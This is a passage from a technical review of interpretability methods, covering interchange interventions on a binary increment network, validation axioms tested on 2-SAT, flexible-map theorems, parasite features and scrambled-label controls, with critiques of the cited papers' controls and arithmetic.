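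Lu and colleagues give chance as 0.5, but a swap that did nothing would score 0 in a network that adds correctly. They only use pairs in which the variable differs, and in the program, swapping the variable in those pairs always flips the output bit. The carry's score of 0.53 after the first attention step therefore means that swapping along the best direction there flips about half of the output bits. Swapping the retrieved bit would have this effect, because it differs in half of the pairs.

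The experiments also included several controls. Replacing XOR in the third step with AND or OR lowered the output variable's accuracy to 0.52 and 0.54. In an untrained network, the correct program scored 0.50 or 0.51 on all three variables. In a network trained to subtract one, the retrieved bit still scored 0.97, but the carry and the output fell to 0.54 and 0.52. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a variable from the activity, were right at least 97% of the time, but swapping along their directions gave accuracies of only 0.68 to 0.82. A direction can contain information about a variable without being the one the network uses.

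At 16 bits, the network had memorised its training numbers by about step 1,800 but did not get new numbers right until about step 18,600, a delayed generalisation known as grokking. Lu and colleagues repeated the search throughout training. The lowest of the three accuracies rose from 0.56 at step 12,500 to above 0.95 by step 18,600. The retrieved bit improved first, then the carry, then the output, the same order in which the program uses them.

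### What the output variable adds, and a rival program

Testing the output variable adds almost nothing to a comparison of outputs. Ignoring any final normalisation, the network prefers 1 to 0 when w · h is positive, where h is the activity after the last MLP and w is the row for 1 minus the row for 0 in the matrix that produces the logits. Swapping the activity along w gives the base the source's value of w · h, and therefore the source's output bit. The swap works in any network that gives the right answers, even one that looks them up in a table.

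It also makes the training curve puzzling. From step 1,800 the network's output was right for every training number, so output swaps between those numbers should have worked from then on. The low swap accuracy at that stage makes sense only if most of the pairs contained numbers outside the training set.

The carry's accuracy of 0.92 after the last MLP is even harder to explain. If two numbers have the same output bit, 1, at some position but only one has a carry there, the program predicts that swapping the carry turns the output to 0 whichever number is the base. The swap must therefore lower w · h in both cases. But exchanging base and source reverses the sign of the change, so at most one of the two predictions can be correct. About half of the pairs with different carries have equal output bits, which limits the accuracy to about 0.75. A final normalisation step could loosen this limit,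 but it is hard to see how it would raise the limit to 0.92.

The wrong specifications are weak controls because comparing ordinary outputs is enough to reject them. With AND in the third step, the program turns 0110 into 0000, and with OR it fails on every odd number. By the paper's own definition, the change should also have affected the scores for the other two variables, the retrieved bit and the carry. If there is no carry, the AND program predicts 0 whichever bit we insert, while a network that adds correctly outputs the inserted bit. Yet the scores stayed at 0.98 for the retrieved bit and 0.96 for the carry. Lu and colleagues explain that only the output's equation had changed, but the definition compares final outputs, which depend on that equation.

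This leaves the retrieved bit and the carry after the first MLP as the informative results. They are evidence against a network that stores whole answers, since such a network would not need a separate carry. But more than one program is consistent with them. An MLP takes input from only one position, so attention must first bring it information about the bits further right, and the three-step program omits this step. Attention could count the 0s to the right of the current position, with the carry being 1 when the count is zero. Or it could find the position of the last 0, and every bit from there on would flip. On 1011, the last 0 is at position 2, so the second, third and fourth bits flip and the output is 1100.

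A position has no 0 to its right exactly when it is at or beyond the last 0, so both versions contain the same carry and would get the same score. Copying a value between positions would distinguish them. At the third position of 1011, the count of 0s to the right is zero and the last 0 is at position 2. Copying the count to the first position of another number should flip the first bit, but copying the position of the last 0 should leave that bit unchanged, because it comes before position 2. We would have to do the copying after the first attention step and before the MLP, and we would need a new search for the direction that holds this value.

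The longhand program is a less plausible alternative. The network outputs the leading bit first and no position can attend to later ones, so a carry can't pass leftwards from one output position to the next.

### Checking every step

Interchange intervention accuracy is measured by changing activity inside the network and comparing only the final outputs. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the intermediate states as well. This requires a way to translate the network's activity into the specification's values at every step, and a way to translate those values back into activity. The paper sets four requirements, which it calls axioms.

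| Axiom | What the specification replaces | What must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | All steps so far | The intermediate state |
| Component equivalence | One step, starting from the network's own state | The intermediate state |
| Prefix replaceability | All steps so far, after which the network finishes | The final output |
| Component replaceability | One step, while the network does the rest | The final output |

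Each requirement may fail on at most a fraction ε of inputs, and the tester estimates its failure rate from a sample. Testing each step separately isn't enough, because the errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on as many as 20%.

Palumbo and colleagues tried this on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Each of their formulas uses at most five variables and has ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₂", which must all be true at once. A two-layer transformer learned to classify the formulas with 99.76% accuracy. According to the specification, the first layer groups the symbols into clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer test the formula against the 32 possible assignments of values. The network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

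The first layer's clauses matched the specification on every test formula when order within a clause was ignored, but 85% of formulas failed when the order also had to match. For the 34 neurons, Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions. In the simpler one, each neuron is active when at least one assignment from a fixed set makes the formula true. The other uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active. The table gives upper 95% confidence limits on the errors.

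| Description of the neurons | Intermediate state wrong | Final output different |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of assignments | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

Comparing only final outputs would favour the simpler description, even though it describes the neurons less accurately. A program that was always right would disagree with this network on about 0.24% of formulas. The simpler description disagrees with the network about as often, so it probably matches well because it gives correct answers. An intermediate state counts as wrong if any of its 34 values is wrong, so the decision trees' 18.2% error rate on these states would mean an error rate of about 0.6% per neuron if errors were independent.

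The results also depend on how values are translated between the specification and the network. Palumbo and colleagues count any activity above 0.5 as "true", but they set the neuron to 2 when they turn a "true" value back into activity. Without this amplification, the decision trees changed the final output on 25% of formulas. Palumbo and colleagues also tested an earlier explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. One intermediate state matched perfectly when they treated states with the same later effects as equal, but it never matched when they rounded the values to one decimal place. A specification therefore has to include a rule for how precisely its intermediate values should match.

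A specification can meet all of these requirements without being informative. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that any circuit is an interpretation of itself, and a folded network passes causal checks for the same reason.

### Maps that are too flexible

A search for a single direction assumes that the network stores the variable along a straight line. If it doesn't, a more flexible map between the activity and the specification's variables might find it, but such a map could also appear to find a variable that the network doesn't store. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof assumes that every layer retains enough information to identify the input, that some activity in each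 layer produces each possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

This is roughly because a flexible map can compute the carry from any activity that identifies the whole input and put the result in a separate coordinate, even if the network never uses a carry. Swapping that coordinate creates combinations that don't occur in ordinary runs, so the map can translate each of them back into some activity that produces the predicted output.

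Sutter and colleagues then showed that training can find such maps. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights and sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size and also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that can't do the task.

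The most direct way to address this theorem is to restrict the map. When the map was limited to rotations, accuracy for the 410-million-weight model came close to perfect only at the end of training and roughly followed the model's own performance. Lu and colleagues used a single direction, and their untrained network stayed at 0.50, so the theorem does not explain their scores.

However, restricting the map to linear functions assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, but it cites small recurrent networks that store sequences this way. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear storage. Without such a reason, they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

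Testing on unseen inputs also helps, but the test data must differ from the training data in a way that matters. The flexible map did well on new sentences with familiar names, but its accuracy was low when the names were absent from its training data. Making the test data different enough is difficult for the carry in binary increment. A 16-bit number has a carry into its leading bit only if the other 15 bits are all 1, which is true of just two numbers. Every pair for that position contains one of them, so training and test pairs inevitably overlap.

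### Directions that join unrelated features

Even simple maps can mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how a swap can connect two features that the network keeps apart. Suppose direction d separates sentences about a man from sentences about a woman, and direction s, at right angles to it, determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. Let r = (d + s)/√2. If the source differs from the base by 2 along d and by nothing along s, the swap adds

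(2/√2) r = d + s

to the activity. The activity has now moved by 1 along s, which may be enough to change "is" to "are". It looks as if the subject's gender controls the number of the verb, although no such connection exists in an ordinary run. Sutter and colleagues found a map that produced this effect in a Pythia model with 1 billion weights. The map was a rotation followed by a linear change in two dimensions, only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. They also prove that rotations can produce such effects under stricter conditions.

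They then examined a more plausible variable in Llama 3.1 8B, the carry in two-digit addition. The sum 27 + 64 involves a carry, so replacing it with the no-carry value from 18 + 11 should turn 91 into 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the richer map succeeded. Removing the two dimensions it used lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model could therefore add almost as well without the supposed carry. A similar map could also make the carry change the sum by amounts other than ten, which makes no sense in addition.

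The removal test is not conclusive, because language models sometimes compensate for missing parts, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. It would still be a useful check on the increment network. If the carry direction matters, replacing its activity with a constant should cause errors wherever the carry decides the output.

Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion in 2024, in which d has no effect on the output and s is inactive in ordinary runs. Wu and colleagues replied that a real variable may also lie partly along directions with no later effect, so a swap that uses such directions isn't necessarily misleading. Sutter and colleagues treat Makelov's illusion as a special case of their own and attribute the error to joining two causally unrelated features. It is easy to tell whether gender and verb number are unrelated, but this can be difficult for quantities inside an algorithm,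 since most of them depend on the same input.

A separate objection is that several explanations can pass the same test, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found in very small networks. The two versions of binary increment are another example. Ruling out joined features doesn't solve this problem, because a network could use the carry exactly as the test suggests and still compute it either way.

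### Controls for the search

An untrained network is a useful control for the map's flexibility, but it lacks the organised features that a search could combine. Searching the trained network for a false variable is a better control for that possibility. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, scrambled the labels of the variable under test and then fitted a direction with the same procedure.

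The experiments tested whether a language model uses the hint that caused its answer when it explains that answer. In one model, a direction for the hint predicted the hint well (R² of 0.95), and changing the activity along that direction had a clearly larger effect than changing it along a random direction of similar geometry. But directions fitted to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. Most of the effect therefore came from the fitting procedure or from general sensitivity at that point in the network, which the comparison with a random direction had not revealed.

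For a specification, the tester could shuffle the carry values among the inputs, repeat the search, and report how far the real variable's accuracy exceeds the shuffled variable's. Eftekharizadeh also recommends measuring how much each swap changes the activity, because directions of equal length can produce changes of different sizes. In a fourth model, one result passed the scrambled-label test, but the real and scrambled directions changed the activity by different amounts, which weakened the conclusion.

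A specification with the right outputs but the wrong internal steps is a stricter control than one that replaces XOR with AND. If it scores as well as the preferred specification, the swaps have not distinguished the two. Palumbo and colleagues come close to this comparison with their two descriptions of the 2-SAT neurons, because both nearly match the network's outputs and only the intermediate states distinguish them.

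Failing to find a specification's variable in the model is weak evidence against the specification, because the model may store the variable in another layer or in a form that the map cannot capture. For example, Llama adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, yet searches using rotations do not find a carry variable in it. Sutter and colleagues note that Llama might still store one non-linearly.
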